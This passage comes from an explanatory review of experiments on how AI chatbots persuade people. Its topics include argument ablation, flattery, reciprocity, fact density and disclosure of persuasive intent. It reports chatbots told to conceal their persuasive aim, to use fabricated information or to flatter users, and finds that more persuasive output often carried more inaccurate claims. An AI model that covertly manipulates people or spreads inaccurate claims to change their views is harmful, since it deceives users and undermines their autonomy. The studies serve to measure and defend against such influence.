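*M* is 1 when the shares are equal and 0 when only one of the two uses such words. If pronouns make up 12% of the user's words and 8% of the chatbot's, *M* is 1 − 4/20, or 0.80. The evaluator averages *M* over several categories and the whole conversation, because one short message contains too few words for a reliable share. The average should be clearly higher in the matched group. If it isn't, the treatment failed, and a null result is not evidence about the effect of matching.

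A chatbot that matches the length of participants' messages can end up changing its arguments too. If it answers a five-word message in five words, it has to leave out most of its case, so people who write briefly would get fewer reasons. The evaluator can either not have the chatbot copy length, or spread the same claims over more messages for those people. She should also ask participants at the end whether they noticed the copying, since people may turn against a chatbot they catch copying them.

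The closest chatbot evidence concerns groups rather than individuals. According to Yazan and colleagues, a 2025 study by Basoah and colleagues found that people relied less on language models that used their own sociolect, the variety of a language that a social group speaks. This is a reason to doubt that similarity always helps. But a machine that adopts a minority's speech may seem like a caricature, while a user might not object to one that only picks up her punctuation. The tailored assistant in the flood-barrier experiment used people's backgrounds, not their way of writing. None of these studies isolates the effect of mirroring an individual user.

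### Reciprocity

To test reciprocity, the evaluator has to separate the effect of feeling obliged from the other effects of the favour. In Regan's experiment, some participants got their drink from the experimenter, who had no tickets to sell. For the tenant with the deposit dispute, one group can get the table of dates from the chatbot, while a second group gets the identical table from the research team before the conversation starts. A third group gets no table. All three groups then get the same recommendation. If people feel obliged to the chatbot only when it made the table, sign-ups should be higher in the first group than in the second. The difference between the second and third groups shows the table's effect without any obligation to the chatbot, for example from putting people in a good mood.

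This comparison has a flaw when the favour comes from a chatbot, because a good table is also evidence of competence, whereas a bottle of Coke is only a favour. One solution is to add a fourth group that sees the chatbot make an equally good table for somebody else, so they learn that it is competent but owe it nothing. Another is to use a favour that requires no skill, such as letting users skip a tedious part of the survey, so that those who then sign up have learned nothing about the chatbot's knowledge of tenancy law.

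The favour must also be unrequested, and it should not change how useful the recommended product is. A table that solves half of the tenant's problem might reduce her need for legal help, which would hide any effect of obligation. A sensible addition would be a request that benefits only the chatbot's developers, such as completing an extra questionnaire, because she would have few reasons to agree besides a sense of obligation.

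Vonschallen and colleagues list reciprocity among the strategies an AI agent could use, but their experiment varied what the agent knew and did not isolate the effect of favours. The most relevant evidence on machines is still Fogg and Nass's finding that people worked harder for a computer that had just helped them. Their comparison with a second computer controls for mood but not for competence.

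Vonschallen and colleagues also mention the foot-in-the-door technique, in which someone makes a small request before a larger one, but their experiment did not test it with a chatbot or a robot. To isolate its effect, an evaluator can have a robot ask half the participants for a small favour, such as answering one question, and spend the same time in ordinary conversation with the rest. The robot then asks everyone to complete a long questionnaire. The analysis has to include the people who refused the small request, because leaving them out would remove the least cooperative people from only one group and make the technique seem to work even if it had no effect.

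## Removing the arguments, or slowing them down

The experiments in the previous section kept the arguments fixed and changed a social cue. An evaluator can also remove the arguments, keep the conversation and its social manner, and see how much influence remains. This measures A(1), the argument effect when the cues are present, in the notation of the four-group experiment. Any remaining influence comes from the social manner or from the chatbot having stated an opinion, since some people will defer to it.

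Arguments are harder to remove than compliments. In the reply to the tenant, the evaluator can delete "because the plan covers deposit disputes" and leave everything else unchanged. But in a fifteen-minute discussion, most of what the chatbot writes may be argument. Deleting it would shorten the conversation, and replacing it with stories would make the experiment a comparison of arguments with stories. If persuasion falls, the evaluator therefore needs to check whether the shorter conversation or the replacement text could explain the drop.

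### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand ran the most thorough experiment of this kind, published as *Just the Facts* in November 2026. Two years earlier, they had found that conversations with an AI model reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and they wanted to know why. They used ablation, which means removing one component at a time to see whether the effect remains.

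The two studies included 2,193 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible and gave their evidence for it. A language model summarised the belief in one sentence, and participants rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then talked with the AI for three rounds and rated the sentence again. The model was GPT-4 in the first study and GPT-5.2 in the second. The analysis covers only people who started at 50 or above, and the average starting belief was about 81.

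| Version | What the researchers changed | People | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 1** | | | |
| Full conversation | Nothing: the AI argued against the belief | 333 | 10.9 |
| Just the facts | Told the AI to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| Concise | Told the AI to keep its replies short | 137 | 13.8 |
| Disclosed aim | Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
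| Debate | Told participants that they would be debating the AI | 131 | 11.9 |
| Abstract summary | Left participants' own evidence out of the sentence they rated | 164 | 13.3 |
| Belief rated first | Took the first rating before participants set out their evidence | 137 | 10.3 |
| No facts | Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |
| **Study 2** | | | |
| Full conversation | Nothing | 336 | 14.6 |
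| Single message | Replaced the conversation with one tailored message | 364 | 11.8 |
| Unrelated conversation | Had the AI discuss pets, firefighters or medical care | 203 | 1.4 |

In Study 1, only the no-facts version differed clearly from the full conversation. Adjusted for starting belief, the gap was 7.2 points, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 11.4. Among people who began above the midpoint, 5.7% ended below it after the no-facts version, compared with 16.5% after the full conversation. The AI's social manner doesn't explain all of the 3.8-point change that remained without facts. Study 1 had no group that talked about something else, and in Study 2 beliefs in such a group changed by 1.4 points. The no-facts instructions also told the AI to make clear that it thought the theory was false, so some participants may have taken its word for it.

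The just-the-facts and concise versions also tested the effect of rapport. Costello and colleagues had a second model rate how heavily the AI's first message relied on each of 16 strategies, grouped into five families. Compared with the full conversation, rapport-building fell by 1.4 standard deviations in the just-the-facts version and by 1.1 in the concise one, while rebuttal changed much less. Belief still fell by at least as much as in the full conversation. This comparison gives a rough estimate of C(1), the cue effect with arguments present, that is close to zero.

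Study 1 was also too imprecise to reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points, which is more than half of the full effect. The results make it unlikely that rapport produced most of the change in belief, but it could have contributed two or three points. Removing one feature at a time can also miss features that can substitute for each other. Suppose people will listen to an AI that is either warm or apparently impartial. Removing just one of these qualities would change nothing, but removing both might change a great deal. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test combinations.

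### Telling people about the persuasive aim

In the disclosed-aim version, participants read beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them that their belief was untrue. This version is relevant to the endorsement criterion, which is whether people still accept an influence once they understand it. Participants' belief fell by 1.8 points less than in the full conversation. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the interval is also consistent with an effect up to 6.1 points smaller.

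By contrast, Smith and colleagues' notices about manipulation, which also suggested a hidden incentive, removed most of a chatbot's influence. The conspiracy study disclosed an aim but gave no reason to think it was bad. Perhaps people discount advice when they learn that the adviser may be working against them, not merely that it wants to convince them.

Costello and colleagues describe this condition as removing the AI's apparent neutrality. That seems too strong, because the instructions still asked these participants to remember that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental". The condition shows that the conversation can work on people who know it is meant to persuade them, but not how they would respond to an AI they thought was biased. Some evidence on this comes from a pooled analysis of 2,594 people from three experiments, in which each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale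 was associated with an effect about 2.1 points larger. Among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, the conversation still reduced belief by 10.7 points more than an unrelated one did. Deference to AI may add to the effect, but it can't account for most of it.

### What else the no-facts instruction changed

The instruction ruled out counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations and every other strategy based on reasons. With it, checkable claims about events, records or physical evidence fell from about 12.5 per conversation to 0.7. Rapport-building stayed the same, as it should in an experiment meant to remove only the arguments. But because the instruction removed facts and reasoning together, we can't tell which of them had persuaded people.

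Other things changed too. The AI wrote about a third less, 829 words per conversation instead of 1,226. Length is probably not the explanation, since the concise version was shorter still, at 588 words, and lost nothing. The replacement material is more of a worry. Use of stories and metaphors rose by 1.8 standard deviations and appeals to empathy by 0.6. One participant who believed the government was hiding the truth about UFOs got a reply about the tales of hidden treasure that children hear. (His or her belief fell from 85 to 10, so this sometimes works.)

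People who present evidence and get a metaphor in reply may feel ignored. When participants explained their final ratings, 24% of those in the no-facts group complained that the AI was off-topic or too general, compared with 4% in the other groups. The no-facts instruction therefore made the AI less responsive as well as removing its evidence, and people may have resisted partly because the AI was evasive. If so, the 7.2-point gap overestimates the effect of argument.

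There was also an error in the other direction, because the AI still made some arguments in the no-facts conversations. In one, it asked a believer in an ancient secret society to consider how hard it is for a few friends to keep a secret, let alone a worldwide group over centuries. That is a good argument against large conspiracies, and this person's belief fell from 75 to 50. We don't know which of the two errors is larger.

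An evaluator repeating the experiment could add a version in which the AI disagrees with each of the user's points in turn without giving reasons, as in "I don't think the photographs show that." Another useful version would answer each point with a weak argument, to test the quality criterion.

In the strategy ratings, one standard deviation more rebuttal in the AI's first message was associated with an additional 4.9-point fall in belief, and one standard deviation more citing of sources and experts with an additional 3.2-point fall. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy had no clear association with belief change. These figures are correlations, because the researchers did not randomise the strategies separately. Even if citing experts did reduce belief, it may have worked as a shortcut, since a reader can accept a claim because "experts agree" without examining it.

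### Nineteen models and eight strategies

Political opinions are a harder test than conspiracy theories, which are unusual in that one side often has a great deal of evidence the believer has never seen. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reported three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards a set position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

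The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. Others had it tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, point out that similar people agreed, or draw out the person's views before arguing (deep canvassing). The information prompt told it to concentrate on facts and evidence. Compared with a control group, the information prompt shifted opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3. The moral appeal and deep canvassing prompts did significantly worse than the basic one.

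Across the eight strategies, those that led models to make more checkable claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. The correlation was 0.76, but with only eight prompts it is very uncertain (interval 0.05 to 0.99). The researchers randomised the prompts, not the number of claims. A model that concentrates on evidence may also organise its case better or spend less time on questions, and any of these could make it more persuasive.

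Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the information prompt produced more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts, but the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Multiplying these figures suggests that people received roughly twice as many accurate claims under the information prompt and at least four times as many inaccurate ones. Either increase could explain the extra persuasion.

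A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the nearly half a million claims, and two professional fact-checkers checked a sample of 198 messages. The fact-checkers' ratings correlated well with the model's, at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. Hackenburg and Margetts (2025), in *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, wrongly credit professional fact-checkers with evaluating the claims.

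Falsehood doesn't seem to make the claims persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it persuaded people no better than it did with the ordinary information prompt. This is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which worked on the study, suggests instead that a model that keeps producing claims may run out of reliable facts and start using worse ones. Training models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without reducing persuasion, so the trade-off between accuracy and persuasion is not inevitable.

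### Making the AI as slow and brief as a person

A more direct way to reduce information is to limit how much the AI can write. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, did this as part of four experiments with 6,923 people, who typed messages to a partner without knowing whether it was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. The AI persuaders were leading models using the information prompt. They still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, 5.6 more than the winners of a persuasion tournament, 5.9 more than professional charity canvassers and 8.2 more than random members of the public.

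Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their one-point gain in persuasion could have been due to chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive.

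That lead disappeared when the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed. Its average reply shrank from 294 words to 55 and took about 92 seconds to arrive instead of under a second. Claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. The difference between the constrained AI and the coached debaters was then 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

The constraint also changed how people rated their partner on scales from 0 to 100. Ratings of argument strength and of how much people had learned each fell by about 11.8 points. Feeling understood fell by 6.8 and enjoyment by 6.4, while ratings of how human the AI seemed rose by 7.5. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the constraint acted mainly on information and less on rapport. The ratings lean that way, but feeling understood fell more than half as much as argument strength, so the constraint also affected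 the social side of the conversation. The ratings can't establish what persuaded people, because being persuaded may also lead them to rate the arguments as stronger.

The greater difficulty is that length, speed and the number of claims all changed together. Short replies may seem less thorough whatever they contain, and a wait of a minute and a half may annoy people or give them time to think of objections. To separate these effects, an evaluator could send the AI's full-length replies after a 92-second delay, which changes only the speed. Another group could get instant, full-length replies that make 12 claims in the whole conversation and use explanation to fill the remaining space, which changes only the number of claims. If the delay alone reduced persuasion, part of the AI's advantage would come from leaving people too little time to respond critically.

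The constrained AI made a third as many claims but still shifted opinions by nearly 10 points compared with an unrelated chat, about 70% of the unconstrained effect. At the *Science* study's slope of 0.3 points per claim, removing 25 claims should have reduced the effect by 7.5 points, but the reduction was 4.2. Later claims in a long conversation apparently add less than early ones.

In the fourth experiment, people made a real choice about how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. This shows that the AI can change what people do with a small sum of money, but not whether information caused the change. The AI's instructions were to explain what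 individual donations achieve, but the experiment had no slow or brief version of the AI for comparison. Participants also rated the AI above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how it had persuaded them. The largest gaps were in help with planning the donation and in escalating small commitments into larger ones, which resembles the foot-in-the-door technique.

Most of the effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants from the three opinion experiments rated the same issues again. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision four and a half months later. Some psychologists treat persistence as a sign that people reasoned about a message,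 but too little persuasion survived to say much about whether the AI's effect or the humans' was more durable.

### "Information persuades, so people are reasoning"

All three research programmes suggest that chatbots persuade through information rather than rapport, but the results from the expert study make it doubtful that people are weighing reasons. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People also seemed unable to tell which claims were false. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

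These figures don't show that people were failing to reason, since they may have lacked the information to tell which claims were accurate. Somebody in the middle of a chat usually can't check a statistic about hospital waiting times, and given what they know, a plausible one is a good reason to change their mind even if it's false. The gap between 89% and 75% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on 13 averages. To count accurate claims, the fact-checking model has to judge each claim as well as find it, and errors in those judgements would weaken the relationship between the count and persuasion even if accuracy mattered.

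Questions with known answers provide a somewhat better test. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a paid quiz while a partner steered them towards right or wrong answers. When the partner was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, people chose the answer it argued for 88.6% of the time if it was right and 45.7% if it was wrong. With human partners, whom the researchers paid to succeed, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. Whether an answer was true therefore made a large difference, though some of that difference reflects what people already knew. The gap was smaller with Claude, at 43 percentage points compared with 50, but human partners succeeded so often with right answers that Claude had little room to do better on those.

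Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude did better because it expressed more conviction. In the expert study, the AI used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for such markers of conviction did not shrink its lead. Conviction may matter more for a trivia question, where a confident tone is one of the few cues a person has.

The conspiracy study is the best evidence that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. The concise version had a third fewer claims than the full conversation and worked as well. The single message had fewer than half as many claims as the full conversation and kept an estimated 79% of the effect. Within the conversations, each additional checkable claim about events or evidence was associated with essentially no change in belief (−0.003 points, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.09). This is only a correlation, and the AI may have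 produced more claims for people who were harder to convince. But the AI was responding to reasons the participants had given, and a few relevant answers may persuade more than a long list. People who described themselves as more willing to revise their beliefs also changed their minds more, although they answered those questions about twelve days after the conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why the number of claims predicts persuasion on political opinions, but say their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim may persuade people a little. More claims may make a person more likely to encounter the one that matters to them. Or people may use the heuristic that many arguments mean a strong case, as uninvolved readers did in Petty and Cacioppo's 1984 experiment. Only under the third explanation would people be responding to the number of claims rather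 than their content.

A graph of persuasion against the number of claims won't settle the matter. Suppose each claim has a 10% chance of being the one that convinces a given person. The chance that at least one of *n* claims does so is

P(*n*) = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

This comes to 34% for 4 claims, 72% for 12 and 98% for 37, so the curve rises steeply and then flattens. It would also flatten if every claim added something but later ones added less, or if people stopped being impressed after the first dozen.

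To separate the explanations, an evaluator has to vary the number of claims while keeping the number of reasons fixed. She starts with 12 true claims that support a policy and that readers, judging them one at a time, find relevant and about equally strong. The comparison group gets four of these, drawn at random for each person, plus enough explanation of them to match the other versions in length. The chatbot's tone, speed and number of replies are the same in every version. The table shows how persuasive each version should be relative to the four-claim version.

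| Version | If each claim adds a little | If one claim has to hit home | If people go by the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 relevant claims | More | More | More |
| The same 4 claims, each in three wordings | Same | Same | More |
| 4 relevant claims and 8 irrelevant ones | Same or less | Same | More |
| 4 claims chosen to suit the person | Same or slightly more | Nearly as much as all 12 | Same |

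The irrelevant claims should be true, checkable and on the same subject, such as the year a hospital opened when the question is who should pay for it. They have to look like evidence to someone skimming, but readers in a separate test should agree, on reflection, that they have no bearing on the conclusion. The repeated claims are a useful second check, but their effect is harder to interpret, because repetition can make a statement seem truer and new wording may help someone who missed the point the first time. The evaluator can choose claims for each person by asking beforehand which considerations matter most to them, such as cost, fairness or safety. Everyone should answer this question, including those who will get four claims chosen at random, because thinking about it may change how people read the arguments.

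The explanations can all be partly true, so the sizes of the differences matter more than their direction. If the 12 relevant claims raise persuasion by six points over the comparison group and the padded version raises it by four, about two-thirds of the effect of extra claims occurs without any extra reasons. The evaluator should also run the experiment with one issue that affects participants and one that doesn't. Two-route theories of persuasion predict that padding works mainly when people have little at stake. If it works equally well on people the issue affects, the heuristic is a more serious problem than those theories imply.

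## Testing whether the response was automatic

Adding irrelevant facts to an argument can show that people respond to the number of claims, and adding a compliment can show that they respond to praise. Neither result shows that the response was automatic, because a tenant might deliberately conclude that a company with a friendly chatbot probably looks after its customers. The four features of automaticity (lack of awareness, lack of intention, little need for attention and poor control) need different tests, and every test can give the wrong answer.

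### Distraction and time pressure

If a compliment needs little attention to work, it should still work on people who are busy with something else. To test this, the evaluator varies the compliment and the strength of the arguments, and has half the participants remember an eight-digit number while they chat or gives them only ten seconds to answer each recommendation.

| What the compliment does | Cue effect under distraction | Argument effect under distraction |
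|---|---|---|
| Works with little attention | Same or larger | Smaller |
| Gives people something to weigh | Smaller | Smaller |
| Makes people suspicious if they think about it | Less negative | Smaller |

*What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers?* (Lee, 2010) used flattery to compare two explanations of why people treat machines socially. One is mindlessness, in which people apply practised social habits without thinking. The other is anthropomorphism, which here means a sincere belief that the machine has human qualities. Xu, Chen and Huang (2022) explain in *Deep mind in social responses to technologies* that anthropomorphism predicts flattery will work better from a humanlike character than from plain text. Mindlessness predicts that it will work better on people who think less analytically or are mentally busy.

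In Lee's first experiment, cartoon characters improved people's overall opinion of the computer but did not strengthen the effects of flattery. Flattery made the less analytical participants, but not the more analytical ones, less likely to accept the computer's suggestions. This fits neither explanation well. If flattery triggers a habit of complying with the flatterer, the less analytical participants should have complied most.

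In the second experiment, some participants did another task at the same time. Participants found the flattering computer more socially attractive than one that made generic comments, but were more suspicious of its claims and more likely to dismiss its answers. The suspicion and the dismissals disappeared when people were busy with the other task.

Lee's second experiment suggests that resisting flattery takes attention. It doesn't show that flattery makes distracted people comply, because distraction only removed flattery's negative effect on compliance. Distracted participants may also have hardly noticed the flattery, which would have kept them from becoming suspicious. An evaluator can rule this out by checking whether distracted people still like the flattering chatbot more than the neutral one, which would indicate that they noticed the flattery.

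Xu and colleagues add that thinking less analytically is not the same as being mindless, so the comparison between types of people is weak evidence either way. They instead mapped how 834 participants judged technologies to differ in trustworthiness and in how much they felt like a social presence. They concluded that mindlessness explained the judgements better than mindfulness did. But the study was about how people perceive machines, so it doesn't show whether a compliment changes what people do.

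Related experiments also separate liking from trust. In *How speech type and users' cognitive style affect social responses to computers* (2010), participants played a trivia game with a computer that spoke in a synthetic or a recorded human voice. The human voice made people follow the computer's suggestions more, but did not make flattery more effective. In *When Flattery Backfires* (2026), 167 people got product recommendations from a brand's AI agent, and flattery made the agent seem both warmer and less authentic.

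Kruglanski and Thompson's objection to the two-route theories implies that a compliment may keep its effect on distracted readers simply because it is short. "Your letter is very clear" takes a second or two to read, while a paragraph about tenancy law takes half a minute. The comparison argument should therefore be just as short and easy, such as "The plan covers deposit disputes." If distraction reduces the effect of this argument no more than that of the compliment, the experiment shows that short sentences need little attention, but nothing specific about social habits.

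### Good reasons and bad ones

If people respond to an AI automatically, without weighing its reasons, they should be persuaded about as much when the reasons are bad as when they are good. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people distinguish true advice from false. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions, in most cases with an AI model instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong.

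The assistant was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table pools the experiments and shows how often participants who disagreed with the assistant switched to its answer.

| | AI argued for the right answer | AI argued for the wrong answer |
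|---|---|---|
| First conversation | 82% | 60% |
| Final conversation | 81% | 78% |

A change in the questions better explains why people seem to have lost most of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones within five conversations. Two of the three experiments behind the bottom row used questions participants felt very sure about in the earlier conversations and saved the one they felt least sure about for last. In the third, confidence was about 90% throughout, and the final figures were 78% for right answers and 63% for wrong ones. Jones and colleagues estimate that the gap is about 1 percentage point for people who are 50% confident and 17 points for those who are 90% confident.

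A small gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments is poor evidence of an automatic response, because people can think hard about a false argument and still accept it if they don't know enough to find the mistake. Before the main experiment, an evaluator should give the weak arguments to separate participants, with plenty of time and a reward for spotting flaws. If most of them miss the flaw in an argument, it isn't suitable for this test.

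A large gap in persuasion between right and wrong answers can also be misleading. The AI conceded in 8% of the conversations in which it defended a wrong answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it defended a right one. People may therefore have seemed better at telling right answers from wrong ones partly because the AI defended the wrong ones less persistently. Existing knowledge also widens the gap, because someone who is confident and correct may reject a false argument without reading it closely.

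In one experiment, some participants saw only a line stating the AI's answer, as a control for existing knowledge. Among people who got no feedback, conversations in the first four rounds persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with the AI when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. The line alone persuaded 25% when the AI was right and 32% when it was wrong. So people apparently distinguished true from false answers only when they could discuss them, which suggests that the AI's arguments made a difference.

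Another test is whether people respond to the assistant's track record. In the experiment that ended on questions people were unsure about, without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89% of people in the final conversation, and one that had always been right persuaded 90%. We should expect this even from careful people, because they had no way to know its record. With feedback, the figures were 61% and 95%. The 61% is harder to defend, because when there are only two options and an adviser is always wrong, the sensible choice is the answer it argues against. These participants rated the assistant's reliability at just 2.5 out of 7.

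Participants may have been unable to resist a fluent explanation, or they may have judged that this explanation was sound despite the assistant's record. Their confidence in the final question averaged only about 21%, so chance alone would have led about 40% to switch. When another experiment ended on questions people felt sure about, only 21% followed the consistently wrong assistant. Nobody was paid for correct answers, so participants had little reason to be careful.

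To test whether a social cue makes people worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones, the evaluator has to vary both the cue and the quality of the argument. Suppose people accept 60% of strong arguments and 30% of weak ones without flattery. If flattery raises these figures to 70% and 40%, it makes people more agreeable but leaves the 30-point gap unchanged. If it raises them to 65% and 50%, the gap falls to 15 points, so people have become worse at telling the arguments apart. Jones and colleagues found that flattery in the AI's first message was associated with 2.5 times the odds of success, after adjusting for how the participant opened the conversation. But they did not randomise flattery, so the AI may have flattered people who already seemed receptive.

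### Warning people

Researchers often test whether people can control a response by warning them about the influence, but both reasoned and irresistible responses should persist after a warning. Someone who accepted a conclusion because the evidence was good has no reason to drop it on learning that the chatbot wanted her to accept it, and someone who cannot help responding to praise will keep responding. A warning should eliminate only a response that depends on people not knowing about the influence, and a response can also weaken for other reasons.

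*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on this question. In the last week of July 2026, 1,500 British adults discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot, which they believed was contacting them for a campaign. The chatbot was GPT-5.6 Terra, instructed to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal that aim. It had no information about which group a participant was in, so it could not adapt to the disclosure. Participants exchanged two to six rounds of messages with the chatbot and rated the policy from 0 to 100 before and after.

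| Group | People | What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 509 | An ordinary chat window | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 494 | A card and a banner stating that they were chatting with an AI | 13.1 points |
| Intent disclosed | 497 | The same label, plus the chatbot's goal, method and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made practically no difference. After adjustment for people's first ratings, the difference from no label was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from about −2 to 2. In the labelled group, 98% remembered the label, but it added almost nothing to what they knew, since 98% of people who saw no label also knew that they had talked to an AI.

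The intent disclosure roughly halved the shift. It quoted the chatbot's main instructions, including the instruction to conceal its aim, and a banner kept reminding people that the chatbot was trying to change their opinion. Compared with the AI label alone, the disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3), with an estimated reduction on all 60 policies. Participants also rated the conversation as more manipulative and the chatbot as about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale. They found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign.

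The disclosure halved the chatbot's persuasive effect, but the lost half may have consisted largely of responses to reasons rather than automatic reactions, because the disclosure warned people about an adviser that gives reasons. This chatbot worked mainly by giving evidence. It made about two checkable claims per message and was instructed to build a logical case instead of appealing to emotion.

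People had good grounds to discount those reasons, since they could rarely check them during the chat. When people learn that an adviser was told to argue for one side and to hide that instruction, they are reasoning if they give its statistics less weight, because the instruction makes the statistics less credible even if each one is true.

People may also reject good reasons because they dislike being pushed. Anger hardly rose in this study, which counts slightly against that explanation, but people can resist without getting angry. The disclosure did make participants argue back more. Their ratings of how much they had looked for flaws and argued in their heads rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and 15.5% openly disagreed in the chat, compared with 7.5% of those who saw only the AI label. They may have found real flaws or just resisted more. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured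 the silent arguing after the final attitude rating, so they cannot establish that it caused the smaller shift in attitudes.

The remaining 6.3 points were not necessarily a response to reasons either. About a fifth of the group could not correctly recall the disclosure afterwards. Assuming that the disclosure affected only those who recalled it, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it reduced persuasion among them by 8.6 points. Some participants who remembered it may still have been unable to resist being persuaded.

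In the conspiracy study, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made little difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a similar halving. That study's disclosure also still described the AI as neutral, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr revealed a campaign's script and an order to conceal its purpose. Because they disclosed everything together, we don't know which part mattered.

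A better test would vary both the warning and the quality of the arguments. If the warning stops only unexamined acceptance, weak arguments should lose most of their effect and strong ones should keep theirs. If it makes people distrust the chatbot in general, both should lose about the same share of their effect. The evaluator could also put the warning on a chatbot that presents both sides fairly, and count any loss of useful learning as a drawback of the warning.

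Such a study has to be large because people's final ratings vary widely. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's data, the standard deviation was about 19 points after adjustment for first ratings. With that much variation and four equal groups, a study would need about 1,900 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the warning's effects on strong and weak arguments. It would need nearly 12,000 people to have the same chance of detecting a 2-point difference.

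### Asking people, and helping them resist

The simplest test of awareness is to ask people what persuaded them, but they often don't know, like the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment. Nisbett and Wilson also argued that people explain their own behaviour much as an outsider would, by thinking of plausible causes. An evaluator can check for this by showing the transcript to people who weren't in the conversation and asking what would have persuaded them. If their explanations match the participants', the participants may have been guessing too.

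Self-reports are more useful when combined with a randomised experiment. Suppose a compliment raises sign-ups from 30% to 40%, and 5% of the people who received it sign up and say it influenced them. The compliment must have won over at least 10% of recipients, so at least half of those it won over did not report its influence. Some of them may have known and preferred not to admit it. Anonymous answers help with this, as does asking how much a compliment would influence other people.

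People can also be aware of a tactic and still respond to it. Scientific American describes an experiment in which Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta showed people an advertisement that praised their sense of style and promoted a new department store. Most recognised the flattery and discounted it in their considered opinion of the store, but their quick reaction remained favourable. The evaluator should therefore ask separately whether people noticed the compliment, whether they thought it was a tactic, and whether they think it changed their decision.

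A direct way to test whether people can control their response is to tell them before the conversation to ignore any compliments and judge only the offer. If compliments still affect their choices even when they earn money for choosing the suitable offer, they probably can't stop the effect. If the effect disappears, they can stop it when reminded, though they may not on their own. The instruction can also make people overcorrect and turn down good offers from a chatbot that seems too nice. To measure this, the evaluator gives the same instruction to a group that receives no compliments. If sign-ups fall in that group too, the instruction has made people more cautious in general.

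Pointing out tactics as they occur helps people more. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, an interface called DISARM removed most of a chatbot's influence with notices that highlighted the manipulative phrase in a reply. The notices also revealed the chatbot's hidden incentive, so we can't tell from the drop in influence whether people had been responding automatically to the phrases.

An evaluator could separate the effect of disclosing the tactic from the effect of disclosing the incentive by showing some people a notice about only the tactic and others a notice about only the incentive. A third group should see notices of the same length attached to harmless sentences. If these false alarms reduce persuasion as much as the accurate notices do, people are reacting to the warning itself and not learning to recognise a tactic.

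The DISARM tags were also unusually accurate because the interface took them from the chatbot's own plan, in which it chose a tactic and an incentive before each reply. When Smith and colleagues had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, its agreement with human coders was close to chance, so a working product could not rely on that method.

They then sorted 1,927 messages from the people who saw the notices. In about 40% of the messages, people went along with the chatbot. In 28% they disputed what it had written, and in fewer than 5% they challenged its motives. This suggests that people resisted mainly by examining the chatbot's claims. People who went along more often also changed their beliefs more, with a correlation of 0.28. Smith and colleagues did not sort messages from people who saw no notices, though, so we can't tell whether the notices led people to examine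 the claims more.

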